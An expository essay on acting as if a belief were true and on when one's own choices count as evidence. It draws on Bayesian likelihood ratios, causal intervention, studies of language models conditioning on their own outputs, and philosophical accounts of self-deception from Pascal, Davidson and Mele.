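# Acting as if a belief were true, and treating one's own actions and words as evidence

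## What acting as if a belief were true means

To act as if a hypothesis is true is to behave as one would if it were true, whether or not one believes it. People do this whenever they have to choose before they know. Afterwards, they may treat the action, or something that resulted from it, as evidence for the hypothesis. Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to determine when this inference is sound and when it is a mistake. Researchers who study language models now face a version of the same question, because a model writes each new sentence based on text that includes its own earlier sentences.

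A walker without a map comes to a fork in a wood. She wants to reach the next village, guesses that the left path is the one people use, and takes it. Half an hour later she feels surer of her guess. Whether her added confidence is justified depends on how the walking produced it, which could have happened in three ways.

Her steps can help make the belief true, because boots flatten the grass and keep the brambles back. If later walkers follow the clearer track, the left path becomes the one people use, even if hardly anyone used it the week before. A belief that becomes true because someone holds it or acts on it is self-fulfilling. Once the path has worn in, she is right to believe that people use it, but she would be wrong to conclude from this that her guess was already correct when she made it.

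She can also treat her choice as evidence. "I took it," she thinks, "so I must have known." Her choice doesn't change the path, but she takes it as a symptom of knowledge that she cannot otherwise find in herself. The choice does carry information about the path if it was influenced by traces such as a childhood walk here or some trodden grass at the edge of her vision. It carries none if she tossed a coin, because an event that an agent sets independently of the facts (an intervention, in the language of causal theory) is not evidence of the causes that would normally have produced it.

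Her choice also determines what she sees. On the left path she passes a boot print, a sweet wrapper and a stile with a polished top rail, all signs that other people have used it. But she guessed that people use the left path rather than the right one, and she will never see the right one, which may have twice as many boot prints. Seeing only the evidence that one's own choices bring into view is called selective sampling.

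### Belief, acceptance and pretence

What counts as acting as if a claim is true depends on what the agent wants. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, quotes the philosopher David Velleman's formula that the attitude disposes a person to behave in ways that would satisfy their desires if its content were true. The walker goes left because she guesses that the village is that way and wants to reach it, but someone who shared her guess and wanted solitude would go right.

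Velleman set out the formula to argue against it as a definition of belief. Traditional dispositionalists hold a similar view, that to believe a claim is to be disposed to act as though it is true. Others take the disposition to be only an outward sign of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces one standard objection to Roderick Chisholm, who pointed out in the 1950s that people with the same belief behave differently if their desires differ. Two people may both expect rain, and the one who likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home. The link also fails when a person hides an opinion, as a Muscovite in 1937 might have hidden the belief that Stalin's purges were wrong. If the dispositionalists were right without qualification, then a walker who acted consistently enough as if people used the left path would already believe that they did, and no inference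 would be needed to get from her actions to the belief.

In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston treats acting as if a claim were true as only one part of believing it. He describes belief as a bundle of tendencies: to say yes when asked whether the claim is true, to use it as a premise, to be surprised if it turns out false, to act in ways that would make sense if it were true, and to feel that it is true when one considers it. Nobody can produce that last tendency by deciding to. Alston writes that if he were asked to believe on the spot that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he would not know what button to push.

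Acceptance, by contrast, is something one does. Alston takes the idea from L. Jonathan Cohen, who defined it as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", whether or not one feels p to be true. Alston's example is the captain of a defensive football team who has to line up his players before the opposing quarterback calls a play. A plunge through the middle looks most likely, so he reasons from that assumption and arranges his defence to meet it, though he does not feel sure that it is coming. The walker at the fork is in much the same position, having to choose a path before dusk.

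Alston would add that the walker need not even accept her guess. In his usage, accepting a claim means regarding it as true, whereas one can adopt a working hypothesis for a limited purpose, or try it out in practice, without taking a stand on its truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance involves a decision to stop inquiring and act as though the matter is settled, although new evidence can reopen it. A walker who is testing her guess keeps checking whether the signs support it and turns back after a mile of unbroken nettles, while one who has stopped inquiring may continue for some time.

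A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and refuse to accept it in another. A person may believe that a ladder is stable and still decline to rely on it until they have checked, because a fall could do so much harm. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, objects that Bratman's notion breaks down into simpler attitudes and is useful only as shorthand. Paglieri may be right, since a belief that the left path is the more likely one, together with a need to move before dark, would explain everything the walker does. But neither the belief nor the need amounts to being sure of the path, and this matters when she treats her walking as evidence.

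Writers use different terms for these attitudes. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, use "acceptance" for every attitude of regarding a claim as true, including belief and assumption, and they grant that assuming something disposes a person to behave as if it were true. In their view, belief differs from other kinds of acceptance because people form and revise it in response to evidence, and because it is correct if and only if it is true. When someone deliberates about whether to believe that people use the left path, they argue, the question immediately becomes whether people do use it. This doesn't happen when someone deliberates about whether to assume it. The walker may have excellent reasons for the assumption (the light is going, and standing still would be worse), but none of them is evidence about the path. If an hour later she remembers only that she had good reason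 to go left, she can easily mistake it for a reason to believe that people use that path.

Pretence also looks the same from outside. Langland-Hassan, in *What it is to pretend*, separates two senses of "acting as if". One means pretending. The other means acting as would be appropriate if the claim were true, which a surgeon does sincerely during a heart operation. The walker acts as if in this wider sense, which leaves open what she believes. Langland-Hassan's first attempt at defining pretence adds that the person believes the claim is false. The walker would be pretending if she had read on a signpost that everyone takes the right-hand path, but led a child down the left-hand one in a game of being the old forester who knows the way.

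The definition then needs repair, because people can pretend things they also believe. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, two-year-olds at a make-believe tea party watched him turn one cup upside down and shake it. They said that cup was empty, which it was. Langland-Hassan amends the definition to require that there is something in the pretence that the pretender does not believe. The children meet this requirement because they treated the other cup as full in the game but did not believe it was.

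People ordinarily keep what they pretend separate from what they believe. Children who spill imaginary tea do not expect a wet table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) reports that Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this quarantining and calls its failure contagion, as when someone who has imagined a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door. Alston observes that acceptance can also lead to belief, since a person who accepts a religion without feeling sure of it may come to believe it as they become more involved in religious life. The tendency to believe what one practises also figures in some accounts of self-deception, in which a person acquires or keeps a false belief, against the evidence, because of a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the case of an atheist who sets out to acquire a belief in God because it seems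 the best bet. So there is good reason to think that acting as if something were true can produce belief in it. Whether it also supplies evidence is a separate question that takes some arithmetic to settle.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers and statisticians put on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Let H be the hypothesis that the left path is the one people use, and suppose that at the fork the walker gives it a probability of 0.5. A little way along she finds fresh boot prints. She reckons that she would find such prints with probability 0.8 if H is true and with probability 0.2 if H is false. Conditioning means updating on an event by asking how probable it was under each hypothesis, and Bayes' theorem gives the result, where E is the discovery of the prints:

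P(H given E) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The same calculation is quicker in odds. She starts at one to one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false, which here is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying her starting odds by 4 gives four to one, or a probability of 0.8 again. Doctors use the same ratio to judge a diagnostic test, dividing the rate of true positives by the rate of false positives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the general rule that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if and only if it is more probable given the hypothesis than given its negation. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it is.

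Suppose the path loops back and she mistakes her own footprints for someone else's. She would have left them whichever path people use, so the ratio is 1 and, by the rule, her probability should stay at 0.5. The prints are self-generated evidence, meaning an action, statement or result that the reasoner produced and then uses to judge a hypothesis.

Or suppose the prints do belong to other people, but the wood is so popular that even its less-used paths have many. If the probability of finding prints when H is false is 0.7, the ratio drops to about 1.14 and her confidence should rise only from 0.5 to 0.53. To choose between 0.2 and 0.7, she needs some idea of what a less-used path in this wood looks like, which she can't learn by walking the left path.

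What counts as evidence also depends on what a person already believes. Suppose a walker guesses which way to go and takes the left path. A forester who sees her, and who knows that most walkers there are locals, can reasonably become more confident that people use that path. She can't draw the same conclusion from her own choice, because she remembers that she guessed.

Conditioning revises an opinion about a fact that the new information doesn't change. It therefore doesn't describe the wearing of the path, because she and the people who follow her change the fact by walking there. If the probability that people use the left path is higher next summer, that will be because more of them are using it.

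### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the context, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the same computation again. Given "The cat", the model may draw "sat", and it then works from "The cat sat". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes the model as a fixed mapping from contexts to probability distributions. Suppose a model is writing advice for the walker, gives "left" a probability of 0.55 and "right" 0.45, and draws "left". The text now contains "left" but doesn't record how close the two probabilities were, although a model could in principle recompute them from the preceding words.

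The model's own earlier sentences thus become input. Højer points out that if a model always picks the most probable token, and "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat", then typing "The cat" and typing "The cat sat" produce the same text. It makes no difference who supplied the word, unless the context marks who wrote what, as it does in chat systems. The model also carries nothing from one step to the next that it could not recompute from the context. The walker can remember that she guessed, but a model's nearest equivalent is a sentence in the context saying that the earlier statement was a guess, or earlier words from which it can work that out.

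Many language models now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. According to Højer, developers typically do this by first showing the model many examples of written-out reasoning and then using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Højer argues that "inference" would be a better name than "reasoning", even though longer chains improve benchmark scores, because the training reproduces regularities in text and does not guarantee logical consistency. Under either name, the model computes its conclusion from a context that includes its own earlier statements. An early statement can therefore serve as a premise later, even if the model was almost as likely to write an alternative. The phrase "acting as if" suits this case because we can use it without first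 deciding whether language models have beliefs.

Several kinds of evidence bear on when such a step is sound and how often people and models take it when it is not. Formal analysis works out when an action changes the probability of a hypothesis. Philosophers have argued over self-deception and beliefs that develop through practice. Psychologists have had people choose, speak or act, and then measured what they believed. Studies of everyday and clinical behaviour follow people whose choices determine what they observe. With language models, researchers can rewrite the earlier text and measure how the conclusion changes.

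## When a reasoner's own action is evidence, and when it is not

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and those people usually knew things they left out. When a model generates text, its own earlier words look just like words a person wrote. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what goes wrong when a system treats its own choices as if an informed person had made them. It reduces the problem to a game with two boxes.

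One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is right because an expert would never have opened that box if the frog were inside.

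Now suppose that the model has to play, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It imitates the expert by drawing a box from its own prediction of what the expert would do, which amounts to tossing a coin. Say that it draws box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' theorem gives

P(prize in box 1 given choice of box 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

If the coin flip had selected box 2, the same calculation would have given a probability of 1 that box 2 wins. The model therefore predicts a win whichever box it picks, but it wins only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

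The calculation fails because the model's choice has a different cause from the expert's. In the records, the position of the prize determined which box the expert opened, so the expert's choice was a clue to the position. The coin has no connection to the prize's position. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a farmer and a lawn sprinkler. The sprinkler's running time depends on the season, so a farmer who finds it running can infer something about the time of year. But turning it on by hand tells the farmer nothing about the season, though it still makes the pavement slippery.

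To treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a), the model replaces the expert's probabilities of choosing box 1 (1 if the prize is there, 0 if it isn't) with its own, which is 0.5 in either case:

P(prize in box 1 given do(choose box 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The choice cancels out, so the belief does not change. The general formulas also cover the case where the model looks inside the box. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box chosen, and o what the model finds there. The sums in the denominators run over both possible positions of the prize, written θ′.

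Conditioning: P(θ given a, o) = P(θ) P(a given θ) P(o given θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a given θ′) P(o given θ′, a)

Intervention: P(θ given do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o given θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o given θ′, a)

The two formulas differ only in the term P(a given θ), the probability of the choice given the prize's position. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The second formula correctly gives box 2 a probability of 1. The first gives zero divided by zero, because the model has already ruled out the only arrangement in which box 1 holds the frog.

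Neither formula rules out acting on a guess. Ortega and colleagues point out that drawing a box from the model's prediction is equivalent to picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and then doing what an expert would do if it were true. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling, and it is a respectable way to learn by trial. The model acts as if the prize were in box 1, looks inside, and learns from what it finds. It makes an error only if it also treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is.

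A similar separation may exist in the human body. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, so that people do not mistake the effects of their own movements for events outside the body. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

The arithmetic also depends on the direction of causation. If choosing a box made someone put the prize in it, then do(choose box 1) would justify certainty that the prize is in box 1. A walker who treads down a path is in a milder version of this situation, because her steps help make it the path that people use. A reasoner therefore needs some account of what causes what before applying the do-formula.

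### An expert who is sometimes wrong

Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion persists when the expert's choices are partly random, but they leave the reader to check this. The figures below are a new calculation from their formulas, for an expert who picks the right box 80% of the time. Suppose also that the model names a box several times before anyone opens one, drawing each choice from its current prediction of what the expert would say.

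The model starts with a belief of 0.5 that the prize is in box 1, and it names box 1. Conditioning on that choice multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and raises the belief to 0.8. The model then predicts that the expert would name box 1 again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and draws its second choice from that prediction. If the second choice matches the first, the belief rises to 0.94, and a third matching choice raises it to 0.985. This happens in 52% of runs, so the belief often becomes nearly certain within three choices although nobody has looked in a box. If the model instead treats its choices as interventions, do(a), the belief stays at 0.5.

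A model that treats its own actions as evidence may not correct the mistake even after seeing real results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and each of the others on 25%. The model imitates an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers tested two ways for the model to treat its own pulls, running each three times for twenty pulls. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best, it settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the third arm nineteen times and won five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

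The model kept choosing the third arm despite losing because it treated its own choices, as well as their results, as evidence. A pull of the third arm is six times as probable if that arm is the best as it is if another arm is (0.6 against 0.1). A loss on that pull is a third as probable (0.25 against 0.75). Counting both multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2, so each losing pull doubles the odds that the third arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best. If the model counted only the result, each loss would divide those odds by three.

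### A test that the deluded imitator passes

One might hope to catch such a reasoner by watching how its beliefs change. A rational reasoner's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs it may hold later, weighted by how likely it is to reach each of them. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The rule follows from adding up the cases:

P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

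If someone expects to be more confident tomorrow on average, they already have grounds for being more confident today.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who is unsure whether a process succeeds exactly half the time or at some unknown rate, and who starts with equal confidence in each hypothesis. Five successes in a row raise the probability of an unknown rate to 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, while a failure would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average exactly to the current value of 0.84. Metodiev and colleagues conclude that thinking about what might happen next gives the analyst no reason to change the belief.

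The deluded imitator obeys this rule. After the model that imitates the 80% expert has named box 1 once, its belief in box 1 is 0.8. It then names box 1 again with probability 0.68, which raises the belief to 0.94, or names box 2 with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is 0.8, the same as its current belief, because the model draws its choices from the same probabilities it uses to interpret them. In the long run its belief in box 1 approaches either 0 or 1. But its choices follow the same pattern as those of an expert who favors a box picked by coin toss, so the box it becomes sure of holds the prize only half the time.

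Statisticians use almost the same procedure on purpose. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a method in which an analyst starts with the collected data, draws the next observation from their own predictions, adds it to the data, and repeats this until the simulated data settle on an answer. Because the answer is random, as *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (2024) stresses, the analyst runs the simulation many times and uses the spread of the answers to measure the remaining uncertainty. The deluded imitator goes through only one such simulation and treats the result as a discovery.

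The martingale rule doesn't detect the error because it only compares beliefs with one another, not with the box. To find the error, an observer needs to know how often the model is right when it is 98.5% sure. The Martingale Score, a measure for reasoning models that builds on this rule, has the same limit.

The rule begins to reveal the problem once someone opens a box. Suppose the model names box 1 once, raises its belief that the prize is there to 0.8, and looks inside. It finds the prize half the time, so its belief goes to 1 or 0 with equal probability and averages 0.5 rather than 0.8. Anyone who watched many games would notice that the model's confidence in its chosen box falls on average when it looks.

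*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this kind of pattern into a statistical test that doesn't require knowing what the right belief would have been. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the belief, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational reasoner, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. The paper's example is a person who watches two coin tosses and wonders whether both will be heads. She starts at 0.25, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 0.5 and then to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, she drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the reduction in her uncertainty, since she ends up certain either way.

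By the same measure, the model's first choice of a box moves its belief by 0.3 and lowers its uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16, so movement and reduction are both 0.09 and the measure shows no excess yet. Opening the box adds an average movement of 0.34, for a total of 0.43, although there was only 0.25 of uncertainty to remove. Augenblick and Rabin found a smaller excess in more than three thousand people who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. Overreacting to news or giving too little weight to earlier information produces the same excess, so the result doesn't show that the forecasters took their own statements as evidence.

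### What a choice can carry

People should sometimes treat their own past actions as evidence, because a choice is evidence if it depended on information that the reasoner had at the time and can no longer access.

Suppose a woman glimpses under the lids, and such a glimpse identifies the right box 80% of the time. She writes "box 1" on a slip of paper and puts it in a drawer. A week later she has forgotten the glimpse, but she finds the slip and knows how she came to write it. She should assign box 1 a probability of 0.8, just as a stranger who knew the story would. If she still remembers the glimpse, her probability is already 0.8 and the slip adds nothing. Treating the glimpse and the slip as separate evidence would count one look twice and raise her probability to 0.94.

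She may also be unsure how she made the choice. If she thinks it equally likely that she followed the glimpse or tossed a coin, the slip has a 65% chance of being right, so her belief should be 0.65. Three more slips that she copied from the first would not change that. If she had written "box 1" partly because she knew she would enjoy finding it later, as in self-signalling, the slip would be even weaker evidence.

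She has to calculate the likelihood ratio of her choice given all the information now available to her. When that includes everything that went into the choice, any remaining variation in the choice comes from chance or habit, so the ratio is 1. Ortega and colleagues show that in the two-box game, conditioning and intervention give the same answer for someone who can already see the prize, because the choice adds no information about where it is.

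Language models meet both situations. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model asked about a research paper. It guesses that the author is "Maxwell", then treats its own sentence as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. Whatever weak association made "Maxwell" likely is still in the model's parameters at the next step, so the sentence gives the model no new information about the author. A later sentence that relies on it as support counts the association twice.

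Multiplication is different when a model can't produce the answer in one step. Suppose it works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. Højer's observation that a model could in principle recompute anything it carries forward still holds, but here the model would have to repeat the steps. For a model with limited computation per word, "408" records earlier work, as the slip of paper records a glimpse. How strongly it supports the answer depends on how reliably the model multiplies.

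*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary language-model training makes a model's confidence match its accuracy when the model can estimate, from the question alone, how often it would give each answer. The theory predicts that a chain of thought can break this match, since the model may be unable to predict where its reasoning will lead until it has written it out. If so, the written steps contain information that was not available to the model at the start.

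"Maxwell" and "408" can appear in the context as equally plain statements. To weigh each properly, a model needs some way to tell a guess from the result of a calculation, and the wording alone may not show the difference.

Ortega and colleagues apply their formulas to text. In their example, a user supplies the first and third words of a sentence, the model supplies the second, and the model then predicts the fourth. The hidden variable is whatever the human writer knows, feels or intends. Only the user's words are evidence about it, so the correct formula leaves out the term for how well the model's own word fits each possible intention. Omitting that term makes little difference when the user's words make the intention obvious, but a large difference when they are ambiguous. The paper opens with an imaginary conversation with ambiguous words, in which an automated fast-food assistant announces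 cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it to tacos, and it agrees, but when the customer asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers.

### Training the inference away

A trained network has no do-operator to switch on, and if it is trained only on records of experts at work, it learns that actions reveal what the actor knows. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose changing how the network is trained.

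In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the trainer hides the prize and tells the expert, but not the learner, where it is. When the learner predicts an observation, such as what is in the box, the trainer scores the prediction against what is observed. They call this factual teaching. When the choice is an action, the learner predicts what the expert would do and then draws an action of its own, which goes into the history of the game. The expert then reveals the action it would have taken, and the trainer penalises the learner by −log P(expert's action), so the penalty is larger if the learner thought that action less probable. They call this counterfactual teaching, because the score depends on what the expert would have done in the learner's place.

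The scheme works because the learner chose its actions without knowing where the prize was. Suppose it names box 1 and then has to predict again where the expert will point. In half of the games where this happens, the expert points to box 2, so the learner keeps its penalties lowest by predicting each box with probability 0.5, as if it had never named one. Ortega and colleagues prove that a learner flexible enough to find the best solution ends up treating all its past actions as interventions and all its observations as evidence.

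However, the expert has to be present to respond to situations the learner creates. With recordings alone, training has to stop as soon as the learner does something the recorded expert did not do. The trainer can't continue from another recording that begins with the learner's action, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that recording. Ortega and colleagues stress that more recordings would not help, and they leave the problem open. Conversation is more complicated still, because either party might have written any given word, and a model would have to learn each word both as evidence and as an intervention.

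Douglas and colleagues show that the results of a learner's own actions can correct it in place of the expert. They describe a trader with private information who buys before a share rises and sells before it falls. A model trained on the trader's record, without the private information, learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When it trades by itself, it predicts a profit every time. But if its developers then retrain it on its own trades and their real results, it will learn that half of those trades lose money.

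The algebra shows what the retraining removes. In the trader's record, the probability of a result s after an action a is a sum over the hidden facts o:

Σ P(s given a, o) P(o) × P(a given o) / P(a)

The final fraction measures how much more often the trader takes the action when o holds. When the model acts without knowing o, its actions are independent of o, so the fraction equals 1. A model that learns from those results no longer makes false inferences from its own choice.

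Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with fifteen switches. Ten settings of the code never changed and five varied from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, and a small network trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, whether or not it had found the code. Further training on the network's own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced the gap between its predicted chance of success and the true one from 1.39 to 0.18. The network opened the lock about as often as before, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%, so the training mainly corrected its predictions about the results of its actions. The experiment used a three-layer network and an artificial game, and Douglas and colleagues leave extending it to full-scale language models for later work.

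The retraining depends on real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's unchecked text goes back into its training data alongside text by people, training on it will only confirm the delusions. A thousand documents in which the model named Maxwell as the author would make his authorship look well supported.

Some developers now train reasoning models with a method that resembles counterfactual teaching. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one language model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also sees the reference solution. At each point in the attempt, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the student produces the history and an informed teacher supplies the corrections.

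An informed teacher can also pass on the wrong habits. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this kind of training, a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the training can suppress checking and self-correction in reasoning models. The two-box game shows how this can happen even after the delusion is gone. Suppose a player could pay a small fee to lift a lid before choosing. The expert never pays because it knows where the prize is. A student that learns to match the expert will never pay either, although its own belief is still at 0.5 and a look would be worth the fee.

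To treat its own words as interventions, a model would also have to distinguish them from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that models trained as assistants do. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's next-word predictions were less spread out when it continued its own answers than when it continued other models' answers. Before assistant training, the same model showed no such difference. In another model family, the effect appeared after training on texts prepared in advance, without training on the model's own fresh output. But less spread-out predictions about the next word are not the same as a correct belief about the facts. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, report that assistant models gave up to 26% more confidence to an answer marked as their own than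 to the same answer from a user. If a model treated its own answer as an intervention, do(a), the answer would not change its confidence.

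## How philosophers explain self-deception and belief through practice

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer, held that reason can't settle whether God exists, but that a finite stake is worth risking for a chance of infinite happiness. He imagined an unbeliever who agrees that he ought to bet on God's existence but cannot believe. The argument for the bet gives him no evidence that God exists. In notes that Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2* reprints for metaphysics students, Pascal advises him to start as other converts did, "by acting as if they believed", taking holy water and having masses said. He promises that belief will follow naturally.

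Pascal gives more than one account of how this would work. In the passage on the bet, he blames the unbeliever's passions for his lack of belief and expects religious observance to weaken them. If he is right, the practice removes an obstacle, and any good reasons the man already has can then take effect. But Pascal adds that it will also "deaden your acuteness", and the unbeliever answers that this is what he is afraid of. His fear is reasonable, because a man who stops raising objections may be unable to tell whether he has lost the love of pleasure that prompted them or has grown too dull to notice them.

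Elsewhere in Oklahoma State University's selection, Pascal gives the main role to habit. People are partly automatons, he writes, and custom trains the automaton, which carries the mind along without thought. For example, people expect tomorrow to come, though nobody has proved that it will. He recommends habit to people whose minds have already seen the truth, because nobody can keep every proof in mind all the time. For them, religious habit is like the slip of paper on which a woman records what she glimpsed under the lids of the two boxes, since it is as reliable as the look that came before it. The unbeliever has had no such look and has only an argument that believing would benefit him. A habit built on that argument would not make God's existence more probable.

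Pascal also proposes a test to people who say they would give up pleasure if they had faith. He replies that they would soon have faith if they gave up pleasure, and he invites them to try it. If someone does and gains faith, that supports Pascal's psychological claim. It is evidence for God only if faith is more likely to follow the practice when God exists than when he doesn't. Pascal holds that true faith is God's gift, which would meet this condition, but he also writes that custom makes people Muslims and heathens as well as Christians. If custom can produce all of these convictions, then acquiring one of them through custom is only weak evidence that it is true (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

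### Lying to oneself

Someone who follows Pascal's advice tries to acquire a belief for which he admits he has no evidence. Self-deception looks stranger, because the self-deceived person usually has evidence that the belief is false. Philosophers traditionally modelled it on lying to someone else. A liar knows that a claim is false and intends to make his victim believe it. If a husband deceives himself in this way about his wife's fidelity, he is both liar and victim. The static puzzle is that he would have to believe both that she is faithful and that she isn't, which seems impossible. The dynamic puzzle is that he would have to carry out a plan to fool himself while knowing about the plan, which ought to make it fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes much of the philosophical work on self-deception as a response to these apparent paradoxes.

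A person who forgets enough can escape both puzzles. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, imagines a forgetful prankster, Ike, who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false and counts on forgetting it. When he finds the entry weeks later, he believes it. He never holds both beliefs at once, and the plan works because he no longer remembers it. He makes the same mistake as the imitator in the two-box game, because he treats the entry as an honest record of what happened in class when he would have written it whatever had happened.

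The plan can work even on someone who remembers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an atheist who practises her way into belief in God. She may remember her original motive and conclude that God's grace brought her to the truth by a misguided path. She relies on what the philosopher Mark Johnston calls autonomous means, such as the fading of memory and the tendency to believe what one practises, which work whether or not she thinks about them. But much self-deception seems to happen at once. A philosopher may convince herself that her article is excellent while she is still reading the rejection letter's accurate criticisms.

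### Davidson's divided mind

The American philosopher Donald Davidson kept the comparison with lying. In his account, self-deceivers are motivated by their recognition of an unwelcome truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Nazi official who sets out to persuade himself that he has no part in a serious evil because he recognises that he does. Davidson therefore places a boundary in the mind between the conflicting attitudes. A person can believe p and also believe not-p, provided he never combines them into the belief "p and not-p". The boundary also hides the official's intention from his conscious thought, so that his knowledge of the plan does not spoil it. As part of the plan, he might behave as an innocent man would, much as Pascal's convert goes to mass.

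Davidson's account fits people who seem to know exactly which evidence to avoid. The encyclopedia describes Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in biology but never checks her test results. She hurries away when her teacher tries to speak to her, and ignores an email headed "your class performance". It is hard to see how she could avoid the bad news so accurately without knowing roughly what it was.

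However, the account requires a hidden boundary and a hidden intention. Even philosophers who agree that self-deception is intentional would prefer to use only the divisions of the mind they already need to explain ordinary behaviour. Unwelcome beliefs are also hard to explain on this account. A jealous husband may convince himself, on very little evidence, that his wife is having an affair, but it is unclear why he would intend to acquire a belief he dreads.

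### Mele's account without a plan

Mele argues that the puzzles about self-deception come from comparing it with lying. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing them to believe something false. Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk. He believed this but was wrong, so in this sense he deceived his son without meaning to. In the same way, he argues, a desire can distort how a person handles evidence even if the person doesn't intend to be misled.

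He describes four ways this can happen. In negative misinterpretation, a person discounts evidence against what he wants to believe. When a journal rejects Don's article, he decides that the referees missed a complex point, and only weeks later sees that they were right. In positive misinterpretation, a person takes contrary evidence as support. Sid is fond of his classmate Roz. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. Her refusal is more probable if she doesn't love him than if she does, but Sid updates his belief as if the reverse were true.

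In selective attention, a person ignores evidence that is in plain view. Ann, for example, tells herself that considering whether her husband is having an affair would be a waste of time, because he loves her too much to have one. Selective gathering of evidence affects what evidence a person finds in the first place. A historian of philosophy who hopes that Plato shared her opinion searches his works for passages that agree with her and consults commentaries that she expects to help. She finds some obscure support and misses obvious evidence that he disagreed.

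Mele then gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for deceiving oneself into a new belief that p:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on p, or seems to, in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way and not by some fluke.
4. The evidence the person has at the time supports not-p better than it supports p.

He does not think every case must meet the fourth condition. If the historian has searched selectively enough, the passages on her desk may really favour her reading of Plato. Her mistake would then be forgetting how she gathered them. She would probably have found a few such passages whatever Plato thought, so finding them should make her only slightly more confident in her reading.

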